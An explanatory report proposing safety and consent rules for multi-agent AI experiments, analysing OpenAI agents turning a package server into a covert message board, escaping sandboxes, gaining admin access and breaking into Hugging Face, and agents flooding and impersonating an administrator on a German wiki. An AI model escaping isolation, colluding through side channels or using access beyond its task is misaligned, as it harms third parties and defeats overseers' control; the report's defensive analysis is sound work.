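# Safety and consent rules for multi-agent AI experiments

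## The four rules and the terms they use

Suppose a researcher gives twenty AI agents a wiki (a website whose users can edit its pages) and asks them to use it to write a guide to a city's bus routes. While looking up a timetable, one agent finds that it can also write to a stranger's wiki, which a retired bus driver keeps as a hobby, and starts saving its notes there. Other agents find the notes and add their own. The researcher may still get a good guide, but the bus driver is left with pages of text to delete. He can't identify who wrote them, and he never agreed to be part of the study.

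An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. For example, an agent can go to a library's site and renew a loan, as well as tell you when the book is due. Researchers run experiments with many agents to see how they divide work, pass on information or collude. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all acknowledged that their models got into real systems without authorisation during research or security tests, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

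Four rules would protect the driver:

1. Use only infrastructure that the operator has authority over. Otherwise somebody else's machines carry the load and the risk of a test that their owner never accepted.
2. Disable outbound connections. Agents that cannot send anything out cannot reach strangers' systems or leak the experiment's data to them.
3. Write nothing to third parties. People outside the experiment then have no strange pages to clean up and no false information to pass on to their own readers.
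4. Be able to stop every agent at once. Without that, damage spreads while staff work out what to switch off.

Operators also have a duty to inform one another, and the owners of every system involved, about what is running and what has gone wrong. Owners then don't have to reconstruct events from server logs, and colleagues don't restart a run without knowing about earlier problems.

The third rule is needed because the boundaries that block outbound connections can fail and because some experiments need a connection. It also applies to the researchers, who can post to a stranger's site by hand.

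### People, places and connections

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, such as editing a slide deck. The isolation can fail, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox that the company had tested and validated.

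Egress is any outbound connection from the sandbox, such as fetching a web page, downloading a package (a ready-made piece of software), or looking up a site's numerical address from its name. These connections send information out of the sandbox even though the agent stays inside.

A shared surface is any place that more than one agent can read from and write to. It becomes a side channel when agents use it to communicate although nobody provided it for that purpose. The wiki that the researcher sets up for her twenty agents is an ordinary shared surface. A package server exists to distribute software, so it becomes a side channel once agents leave messages on it.

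The operator is the person or team running the experiment and able to stop it. A system owner is whoever has authority over a system that the experiment uses or affects. A third party is a person or organisation that did not agree to be part of the experiment. One person can be both a system owner and a third party. For example, the bus driver has authority over his wiki and is a third party to the study. Third parties have little reason to be on their guard. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga points out that none of the affected companies on the article's list was training or testing such an agent at the time.

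A third-party write is any action that changes, adds to or leaves a record on a third party's system. Scanning means sending requests to many systems to find those with a given property. Probing means testing whether a particular system accepts an action, such as an edit.

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defined the term "control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the definition as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits of its task or of human oversight without anyone directing it to. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a system is the target. The agencies exclude actions that an attacker induced, for instance by planting instructions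 in a web page that the agent reads. This exclusion helps investigators work out causes, but the people affected have the same damage to deal with either way, and the four rules contain no such exception.

### What counts as owned

Owned infrastructure, in the first rule, means systems on which the experimenter has the authority to permit the experiment. Paying for a system does not always give that authority. A researcher who rents a cloud machine has wide control over what runs on it, but the hardware and network belong to the provider, which also serves other customers and whose terms commonly restrict activities such as scanning and simulated attacks. The provider may also be the first to receive complaints, because a site owner who looks up the IP address behind unwanted traffic will often find the provider's name instead of the researcher's. Before agents attack one another on rented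 machines, someone therefore has to read the provider's terms and sometimes ask the provider for permission in writing.

On a university network, the administrators also have a say. Even if a doctoral student bought a server with her own grant, connecting it in the laboratory sends its traffic across a network that other people run and have to keep working. Their agreement covers the network, but not the department's wiki if the library runs that.

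Authority also has a scope. An engineer's permission to run a web shop on a company server does not include permission to let twenty agents try to break it. One way to check is to describe to a named person everything the agents might do, including the unwelcome possibilities, and ask whether that person can approve it on behalf of the system. If the person would first have to ask someone else, the experiment has another system owner.

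### Why fetching a page is already egress

Agents with "read-only internet access" can still affect people outside the experiment, because fetching a page requires sending data. The agent's machine looks up the site's name, connects to the site and sends the address of the page before the site replies. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly record the addresses that visitors request. An address can also contain other information. For example, the address of a search results page often includes the search words.

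OpenAI's post deals only with the danger that an agent leaks a user's private data inside a URL. OpenAI judged a list of trusted sites to be an incomplete solution, so its agents fetch a page automatically only if an independent index has already seen that exact URL on the public web. Otherwise, the agent tries another site or the user has to approve the visit. This is a sensible way to protect a user's private data, which is all OpenAI claims it does, but the site still receives the visit.

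Some sites publicly log their visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Collusion.wiki, which documents a public wiki that AI agents had filled with messages, warns readers that visiting the original site does this. Under the definition above, such a visit is a small third-party write because it leaves a record. A single log entry harms nobody, but thousands of agents returning to the same hobby site could slow it down or increase its owner's bill.

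A site may also change in response to a visit. HTTP, the standard that browsers and web servers follow, separates requests meant to retrieve a page from requests meant to alter something, and calls the first kind "safe". MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* says that servers can still log safe requests or keep statistics on them, and that only the site's own application can ensure that nothing else happens. Some changes are harmless, such as an increase in a visit counter. An early version of the standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, says that nobody can rule out side effects from a read request, and that some sites treat them as a feature.

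Under the standard, as quoted in thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, a client that did not request a side effect "cannot be held accountable for it". This is fair to a person who opens a page and unknowingly moves a counter. It protects an operator much less, because an agent may choose a page precisely for the side effect of fetching it, and then the agent has requested that side effect. The distinction between reading and writing is also only a convention among website builders, so an operator cannot rely on it to keep agents from writing. The agents tracked by the researchers at collusion.wiki left about 18,000 posts, though the researchers think it likely that these agents had permission to read the internet but not to write to it.

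Disabling egress removes the problem, but agents lose access to the live web. A commenter on the forum post *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes a workable substitute: the operator saves web pages beforehand and lets the agents reach only a local server that holds the copies. The copies go stale, so the agents can't do a task about this morning's news. An allowlist, which is a short list of permitted destinations, allows some live access but far less than read access to everything. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that NIST and its partners recommend a strict allowlist, with any necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. A request to a permitted site is still egress, though, and the site's owner still has to accept the visits.

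### What many agents add

A single agent's mistakes mostly end with its run, unless it leaves something behind for another run to find. When twenty agents have a shared surface, other agents are there to find it. The unauthorised communication that OpenAI investigated often began when one agent left a note or a file in an outside system, usually as a memory aid. Other agents noticed it and worked out that they could use the same place to collaborate, so a message board can appear without anyone planning it.

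If each of twenty agents independently has a 1% chance of finding a way past some boundary during a run, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the agents cannot communicate, the expected number that get past is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. If the first one through leaves a note and all the others follow it, the expected number is 20 × 0.18, or about 3.6, eighteen times as many. The 1% is invented, and the 3.6 is an upper limit because some agents do not follow. OpenAI found a few that read the message board, judged the activity on it unethical and declined to take part.

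Notes can carry goals as well as techniques. OpenAI's agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, so one agent's note could change what the agents reading it were trying to do. An operator who checks only each agent's initial instructions will miss such changes.

Stopping the agent that wrote a note leaves the note in place for the next reader. Clearing the notes while agents keep running may not work for long. When OpenAI rebuilt an overloaded server in early July 2026, it unintentionally wiped the agents' message board, and by 8 July agents had made another. Switching off or isolating one machine may not end an agent's activity, because the agent can have access to several tools and connected services. This problem came up at a NIST workshop in May, where participants, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, named revoking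 credentials (the passwords and keys that let an agent in) among the areas that need more attention.

Meeting the fourth rule therefore requires shutdown readiness, which means having tested methods, named people and stated conditions for stopping every agent and revoking its access. OpenAI has since begun to write clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. If the agents share a wiki, the shutdown plan has to cover it too. Staff lock the wiki against edits, copy it for the investigation, and only then clear it. It also helps to build new servers for each run and discard them afterwards, as the US agencies advise where possible, so that the next group of agents can't read notes left on the old ones.

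### Three kinds of permission

An operator may need three kinds of permission if her experiment affects anyone else. Authorisation comes from the system's owner and covers what the agents may do on a given server or network. Informed consent comes from the people whose behaviour the experiment studies. They agree freely after the researcher explains what will happen and what the risks are, and they can withdraw. Ethics approval comes from an ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board), which must find the study of people acceptable, including how the researcher will ask for consent.

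Suppose the bus driver likes the project and invites the twenty agents to edit his wiki. He has authorised the use of his site, though the company that hosts it may have its own terms. His forty regular contributors have not agreed to anything. If the researcher records how they argue with the agents, she is studying them, and the driver cannot consent on their behalf. Even if all forty consented, they could not authorise the use of a server they don't own. The university's ethics board might approve the plan, but it has no authority over the driver's wiki. Boards can sometimes waive the consent requirement for low-risk studies, but a waiver only excuses the researcher from asking the contributors and does not give her the right to use the site.

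An experiment in which only agents use a closed wiki studies no people, so the system owner's authorisation may be all it needs, although many universities want the board rather than the researcher to decide that. If a human moderator joins the wiki and the researcher analyses the moderator's reactions, the experiment does study a person, and the owner's authorisation is no longer enough.

Giving notice is separate from all three. A researcher who emails the driver to say that agents will start editing on Monday has partly met the duty to inform. If the driver does not reply, the researcher still has no authorisation.

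## How agents turned OpenAI's package server into a message board

OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to let its agents use the package server at the centre of the July 2026 incident. The server ran Artifactory, a program from the software firm JFrog, but OpenAI hosted it, so it was OpenAI's own infrastructure. Agents still used it to exchange messages, reach the internet and prepare a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

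According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents often need packages for their tasks, and OpenAI did not want every sandbox to download them from public sites. It therefore set up one server to fetch packages from outside and pass them on. Each run had its own sandbox, and in most runs OpenAI wanted the agents to have no contact with agents elsewhere. But many runs used the same credential for the package server, and it let agents both read and write files there.

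Between May and July, OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the runs. Their decisions are easier to judge against a written rule, such as this hypothetical one: "If agents contact another run, or reach a system that their task does not include, stop the run and tell the person in charge, who decides whether it may restart." This rule benefits from hindsight, and following it would have interrupted some research. OpenAI is now working out when staff must escalate unauthorised contact between runs, which suggests that they had no rule this specific at the time.

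### May: the first notes

On 8 May an agent in a training run (in which a model practises tasks and success reinforces whatever it did) had to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent's sandbox had no internet access. The agent tried to reach the files through the package server and failed, but it left a file on the server in the process. Four days later another agent, which lacked a protein database file, deliberately left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May other agents found such notes and added their own. The agents had turned the server into a side channel without breaking into anything, using the login that OpenAI had given them.

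By 26 May the isolation had also failed, and agents were reaching the internet, partly by using information from the board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload with some web access created a repository (a store of files) on Hugging Face, using credentials that strangers had exposed online. These agents wrote to an outside service more than six weeks before the July intrusion, though OpenAI has no evidence connecting the two events.

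Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents going online without permission. OpenAI does not name the team or say what it did next. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were getting onto the internet. One team knew this, but the leaders who dealt with the server's collapse in July did not know about the board.

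The written rule would have required that team to stop the runs and tell someone, because both of the team's observations meet the rule's condition. It would not have helped earlier, since nobody seems to have been looking. The first file that OpenAI can trace to an agent dates from 20 April. A stricter rule that stopped a run for any unexpected file would have applied then, but staff would soon ignore a rule that made them stop work for every memory aid.

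Continuing had a consequence that nobody could foresee in May. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) compiled a chronology from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. According to it, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June, and this model could read the notes that earlier agents had left. OpenAI later named an internal research model trained for persistence as the main driver of the Hugging Face intrusion. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind that model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit began with legitimate training in teamwork, so the board was probably not the only cause. Still, stopping in late May would have given staff a chance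 to remove the board before the June training began. Wiping the server in July removed the notes but did not undo anything the model had learned from using them.

### 27 June: staff find the board and let the run continue

On 26 June, agents in a security evaluation called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package server. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that test whether an agent can find and exploit a software flaw. OpenAI did not yet know about the takeover, but the next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and worked out that its agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop.

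OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning by OpenAI's employees. Scanning may have looked to the staff like part of the job, since OpenAI had asked these agents to hack. Everything the staff had seen was also happening on OpenAI's own machines, which may have reassured them and made them less careful.

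It is also unclear who made the decision. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the on-call staff "determined" that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI uses the word "advised", which leaves open whether anyone more senior agreed or even heard about it.

Under the written rule, the run would have stopped on 27 June because agents had contacted other runs and reached systems outside their task, and the person in charge would have learned about the board. Instead, agents kept control of the server for another week. Better monitoring, the usual remedy after such an incident, would not have changed the outcome that day. The tool raised an alert and the responders correctly identified the message board, but they had no instruction to stop the run in response.

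OpenAI has conceded the general point. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and uses the stronger "should have" in a shorter account published the same day.

### 4 to 7 July: an outage, a repair and a restart

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server and made it unavailable. On 5 July responders investigated the outage and found an account that agents had created and software that agents had installed. This time the responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI owned the server, so they could do this without asking anyone outside the company.

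However, they treated it as a compromised server. They removed the shared credential from new runs, closed the flaw that had given agents administrator control, limited the requests agents could make, and reported the flaw to JFrog. The leaders in charge did not know that agents in separate runs had been talking to one another for weeks, although a team had seen signs of it in May and responders had described it on 27 June. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after responders opened the security incident.

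Evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI approved the restart and its researchers then launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. The investigation was by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

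The last part of the written rule matters most here, because it makes a named person responsible for the restart. That person would have had to ask what the agents had been doing on the server, and could have found out by reading the agents' own messages in the storage that responders had preserved. OpenAI could also have tested the repair with a small, inexpensive trial, running a few dozen agents on unsolved tasks while somebody read whatever they wrote to the server. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed on the board came from those 198. The trial might have missed the problem, since fewer agents make fewer attempts, but somebody would have been checking for it.

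The repair held only briefly, and agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest runs in the investigators' data had started. By that afternoon agents had found a new way to leave messages on the server, and late that evening one of them started the board that most of the others eventually used.

### 8 to 13 July: nobody was watching

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online and posted them to the board. From 11 to 13 July agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not know about any of this while it was happening (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

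The written rule would have required a stop on 8 July, when agents went online, or at the latest on 10 July. But someone would have had to notice that the rule's condition had been met. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not applied them to these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, though OpenAI has worked on its monitoring since and now knows what to look for. The alert would also have gone to staff who had let the run continue after an alert less than two weeks earlier.

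OpenAI's top executives may already have known that its tests needed more monitoring. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times report that two employees had emailed the executives months earlier to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The newspaper saw the messages, but the employees spoke anonymously.

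An accident on 12 July suggests that stopping most of the agents would have slowed the attack but might not have prevented serious damage. At about 01:30 UTC, many of the agents on the board stopped running at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, and nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI did it on purpose. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, partly because of this and partly because the agents had found little there that helped them. But the remaining agents continued, and early on 13 July they copied source code from Hugging Face. They lost access only when Hugging Face locked them out.

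### 19 July: five and a half hours

After 13 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37.

During those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. At 14:43, according to OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had been in force, and staff had seen the alert at once and classed it as severe, the runs would have paused at about 12:33, about two hours before agents read the secrets.

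When the staff began stopping the runs, they did not know that the same agents had broken into Hugging Face. They learned that on 20 July. They stopped the runs because of odd behaviour inside the company's own network, and their colleagues had roughly the same evidence on 27 June.

OpenAI also stopped ExploitGym much faster than it stopped the model behind the attack. It had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload that used the model's family, and on 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July, ten days after the first stops, it found another saved version from the same family still running and shut that down too. An operator who wants to stop everything at once needs a current list of everywhere a model is running, and OpenAI seems to have had to compile one during the emergency.

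The clean-up shows roughly how far the agents had spread. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages on the package server and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

### How many agents took part

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of those ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

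Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched ever found the board. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% took part in the attack. The calculation in the previous section assumes that every agent follows the first note, so its result is close to what happened among agents that had found the board, but far too high for all the agents OpenAI was running.

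The investigators acknowledge limits to what they could establish. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Their scope began on 26 June and excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, and almost all their data came from 7 July or later. They therefore can't say how many agents used the server for messages in May and June, or why staff let the run continue on 27 June. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their account. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted, and they do mention that it withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

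The larger difficulty was the amount of material. The three researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and they left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also played a smaller part in the attack. They found errors in the agents' work and expect that others remain. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Greenblatt half-jokingly calls the work a "slop-vestigation", and Cotra says the team doesn't believe the model deceived them but has no way to confirm it.

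These limits affect some figures more than others. The number of messages comes mainly from counting entries in the server's records, which followed a recognisable format. The figure of 700 is less certain because deciding whether an agent took part in an attack requires interpreting what it did. The accounts of why agents acted as they did are the least certain. The investigators noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

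### What owning the server did and did not provide

The first rule did some good in this case. Because OpenAI owned the server, it could switch it off on 5 July, keep its contents and later show outsiders what agents had written there. This would have been harder with a rented service and perhaps impossible with a stranger's.

But ownership determines only who may permit an experiment and who may end it. Agents could write to the package server, agents in other runs could read what they wrote, and the server could connect to the internet to fetch packages. Each of these capabilities would have been just as dangerous on a server owned by anyone else. OpenAI acknowledges that denying agents direct internet access was not enough while they could reach the internet indirectly through shared services.

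The second rule therefore has to cover the sandbox and every service the agents can use. Suppose the researcher with the twenty agents blocks all outbound connections from their sandboxes but sets up a wiki that automatically fetches pictures from other websites. Even though she owns both the sandboxes and the wiki, the agents could still send requests to outside websites through the wiki.

### Separate runs need separate storage and credentials

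OpenAI's sandboxes kept each run's computing separate, but the runs shared storage on the package server. In May, that was all the agents needed to leave messages for each other. No firewall would have prevented the first notes, because the agents could write them without breaking in.

A shared credential also makes it harder to respond. If every run logs in under one name, the server's login records don't show which run left a note. And staff can't revoke one run's access without cutting off all the others, which makes them more reluctant to revoke it during a busy week.

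Separate credentials are not enough to stop agents from communicating if they still share storage. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July, and agents had a new board two days later. Shared storage also connects runs that never overlap in time. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation, using a different internal model, found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access.

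OpenAI shared the server because doing so reduced direct contact with outside sites and made package installation more reliable, and tens of thousands of separate package stores would be expensive. It would be cheaper to give all agents one read-only copy of the packages and each run a private area that is deleted when the run ends. The operator also has to hide what other runs have fetched. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents in July first noticed one another because the server kept visible traces of the packages that others had requested.

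Cotra told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their goals are the same, will look hard for holes. Her objection applies well to July, when agents got past a server that OpenAI had just repaired. It applies less to May, because even if more capable agents will find more flaws, an operator can avoid giving them a shared place to write and a password for it.

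### Is communication between agents a problem in itself?

OpenAI says collaboration between agents is not in itself a problem. It trains models to split a task among several agents and provides a tool for them to exchange information. On this view, the problem in July was that agents with different tasks collaborated through a channel that nobody had provided.

Some of the evidence supports OpenAI. The note of 12 May was a request for a missing file, which is what a sensible colleague would send. Some agents on the July board helped one another solve their tasks in the intended way. Agents could also restrain one another through messages. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, it invited the others to consent or veto, and another told it not to write without explicit consent.

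Other messages led agents to drop their restraint. One agent had stopped short of running unauthorised code at Hugging Face because its task did not cover real systems. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it had run for a long time.

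Approved and improvised channels are also harder to separate than OpenAI's position suggests. OpenAI believes that agents began to improvise channels because they had learned from the collaboration tool that working with other agents helps. Developers who train models to cooperate should therefore expect them to look for partners even where the developers have provided no tool for it.

Even harmless messages can ruin an experiment that depends on separate runs. ExploitGym is supposed to measure what a model can do on a given task, and a run no longer measures that if the agent has read another agent's notes. This alone would justify a pause when staff find an unexpected message board.

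OpenAI is right that a message between agents is not harmful in itself, but that does not help staff decide whether to let a run continue when they find one. In May, agents first used the server to reach the internet two weeks after the request for a missing file. In July, the first leak of confidential data from Hugging Face came about two and a half days after the first message on the rebuilt server. If staff wait for a message that looks dangerous, they may have only hours left to act.

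## How agents filled a German wiki with messages

On 11 May 2026, a day before an agent asked for a missing protein file on OpenAI's package server, other agents were trying to write to strangers' wikis on the public internet. One of these wikis, DseWiki, had received more than 15,000 edits from agents by early July.

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for software developers that has grown to 2,640 pages since 2001. It runs on a wiki service in Graz, Austria, owned by the software developer Helmut Leitner, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*. Most newspapers placed it in Germany. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the decade before 2026. People may still have been reading it, since krone.at's *Warum KI-Agenten Website aus Graz kapern wollten* calls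 it a popular place for programmers to exchange ideas.

Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from a report published on 4 September 2026 by four independent AI safety researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. They found the messages in late August while looking for traces of agents on the open web. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) notes that the four worked only from the posts, because only OpenAI can see the agents' reasoning. They therefore had to make some educated guesses.

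### Questions that other agents had already answered

The agents had to look up figures on the web, such as wages in US census data or education statistics from the OECD. They had plenty of time in the first round, but later deadlines fell to about a minute and eventually to 13 seconds. Later groups of agents also got the same questions as earlier ones, so the quickest way to answer was often to find what an earlier agent had written. On 16 June one agent posted a figure for Nevada that it had been given 17 seconds to find. Another agent that got the Nevada question reported answering "instantly".

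Cornelißen considers the repeated questions a design fault and the real trigger of the incident. New questions for each group would have made old notes much less useful. However, operators often have a good reason to repeat questions, which is to compare one group's results with another's. Operators who do this should expect agents to look for earlier answers and leave their own.

The agents probably had permission to read the web but not to post on it. "It seems extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted them to do this," Von Arx said, according to TechSpot. The barrier that should have kept them from posting failed, and DseWiki accepted edits from anyone, so nothing on the wiki's side stopped them either.

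### From a test link to 13,000 edits in a week

Accounts of the first day differ slightly. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) includes a timeline based on the researchers' report, in which agents posted test links on another wiki's practice page on 11 May. tbreak describes that day's activity as attempts to edit several German-language wikis, and dates the first success to 24 May. Both accounts can be true, since the agents tried more than one site. On 24 May they began to leave lists of links on DseWiki, and on 2 June a moderator noticed the lists and cleaned them up.

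Agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, or roughly one every 47 seconds, day and night. They stopped on 22 June, then made a last burst of edits about a different topic on 1 and 2 July.

The start and end dates may still change. Volunteers kept finding more sites after the report came out (Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026), and Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the new findings point to activity before and after the period the report covers.

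The researchers counted about 18,000 posts, while Reuters, which broke the story on the same day, reported "more than 15,000 edits". The two figures are compatible because the researchers' total covers six wikis between 11 May and 2 July, while Reuters counted only DseWiki. Some articles have wrongly attributed all 18,000 posts to DseWiki.

The researchers' downloadable data contains 14,666 edits, fewer than either figure, and 13,403 of them were on DseWiki. The researchers published a redacted version because the original server logs exposed people's IP addresses, and by then the moderator had deleted much of what the agents wrote. This probably explains most of the difference.

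### The moderator's evenings

The moderator may have been Leitner himself, though the press accounts do not say so. According to Business Today (2026), relaying Reuters, the moderator spent at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks deleting pages one at a time. On the worst days, around 20 June, agents created about 400 pages a day and the moderator deleted about 100, so the site gained about 300 unwanted pages a day.

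When the agents noticed that someone was deleting their pages, they made backup copies intended to survive longer. They also replaced the wiki's start page with lists of links nine times, and somebody had to restore it each time.

After the agents stopped on 22 June, the moderator needed five more weeks to clear what was left. The whole job took tens of hours. Cornelißen estimates that agents created about 4,584 pages, nearly twice as many as the wiki's human authors had written in 25 years. Deleting that many at 100 a day would take about 46 days, so reports that the work took six weeks of evenings are plausible.

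The wiki's moderator noticed the messages on 2 June, although Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, writes that nobody noticed the agents until late August. To anyone looking at the site, the messages appeared to be spam, and people who run small websites delete spam without expecting to find out who sent it. An operator therefore can't take a lack of complaints as a sign that her agents are leaving other people's sites alone, because the people who could complain may not know that there is an experiment.

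The moderator spent tens of hours, in the evenings, cleaning up after a test that had nothing to do with the wiki. A busy site might have had several moderators to share the work and software to catch the edits early. Agents looking for somewhere to write may be more likely to succeed on old, quiet sites, where few people are watching and nobody has changed the software for years. Those sites are also the least able to deal with the edits.

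### Damage that deleting pages does not repair

Wikis usually keep a list of recent changes so that regular users can see what others have done. Before May, a visitor to DseWiki could have read a decade of changes in a few minutes. In June the list would have been almost useless, because thousands of agent messages buried any real edit.

Each page that the moderator deleted was also evidence, and much of it was gone by the time the researchers arrived. The moderator can hardly be blamed, since nobody had said there was anything to investigate. The operator should keep a complete copy of everything her agents send, so that a site owner can delete all the pages at once without destroying the only record of what happened.

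According to the news agency dpa's *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, agents also posed as one of the site's administrators in some entries, and created an account with an almost identical username to do so. On a small wiki, people know the administrator by name and tend to accept what he says. A regular user who saw him apparently approving strange pages might have left them alone or blamed him for them. Deleting the false entries does not correct the impression of anyone who has already read them.

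Finally, the messages were useful to other agents because some contained answers and others gave advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions. TechSpot reports that one agent successfully used another's advice 14 minutes after it appeared. Only Leitner and his moderators could remove these messages, and they did not know who was reading the pages or why speed mattered. Search engines and web archives may also have kept copies that neither Leitner nor OpenAI controls.

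The model may also have learned about the wiki during training, so that new agents could go there from the start. Willison offers this as a guess at why so many agents settled on the same obscure site, and asks OpenAI to confirm it. If he is right, agents could return even to a perfectly clean wiki. Their return on 1 July would fit his explanation, but it could equally have happened because the moderator was still weeks from finishing and many old pages remained.

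### Whose agents they were

About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". This is weak evidence of a link to OpenAI, because anybody can type a name, and the agents gave themselves about 3,700 different ones. Their traffic is slightly stronger evidence. Of nearly 17,000 edits that the researchers attributed to agents, 98.5% came from Microsoft's cloud service Azure, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies.

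Other clues pointed more specifically to OpenAI. The researchers found requests from ChatGPT for the wiki's pages, and visits from internet addresses that OpenAI owns. *Ki-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal*, an article on the German technology site ifun.de, dates some of the OpenAI-linked visits to 21 June, the day before the agents' activity dropped off. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably seen the wiki and stopped the agents. A prankster could hardly have arranged visits from OpenAI just before the edits stopped, though one could have invented the names and rented machines from Microsoft.

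OpenAI then confirmed on X that the agents were its own, which its officials had known for weeks, according to Reuters' sources. But dpa reports that OpenAI did not comment on details such as the impersonation, so what the agents did, and why, still has to be worked out from the messages they left. It is also unconfirmed that OpenAI stopped the agents on 22 June.

The agents on the wiki were probably separate from those that attacked Hugging Face. Fortune reports that researchers think so because the wiki agents had permission to use the web, while the others first had to escape a sandbox. OpenAI also says the two incidents were unrelated. If so, two groups of agents began using other systems as message boards in the same month, which makes it harder to dismiss either case as a fluke of one badly designed test.

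### Does "anyone can edit" include this?

Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message board* that DseWiki was open to edits in the same way as Wikipedia. Someone could argue that the agents therefore had permission for what they did, since Leitner had left his wiki open to strangers for 25 years. They could add that every open wiki attracts some rubbish, and that removing it is part of running one.

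The argument is partly right. An open wiki gives permission in advance to people its owner has never met, including clumsy ones. The test links of 11 May, for example, are hard to object to, because a practice page exists so that newcomers can try an edit without spoiling anything. If the agents had left one or two links there and gone away, no reasonable owner would have minded much.

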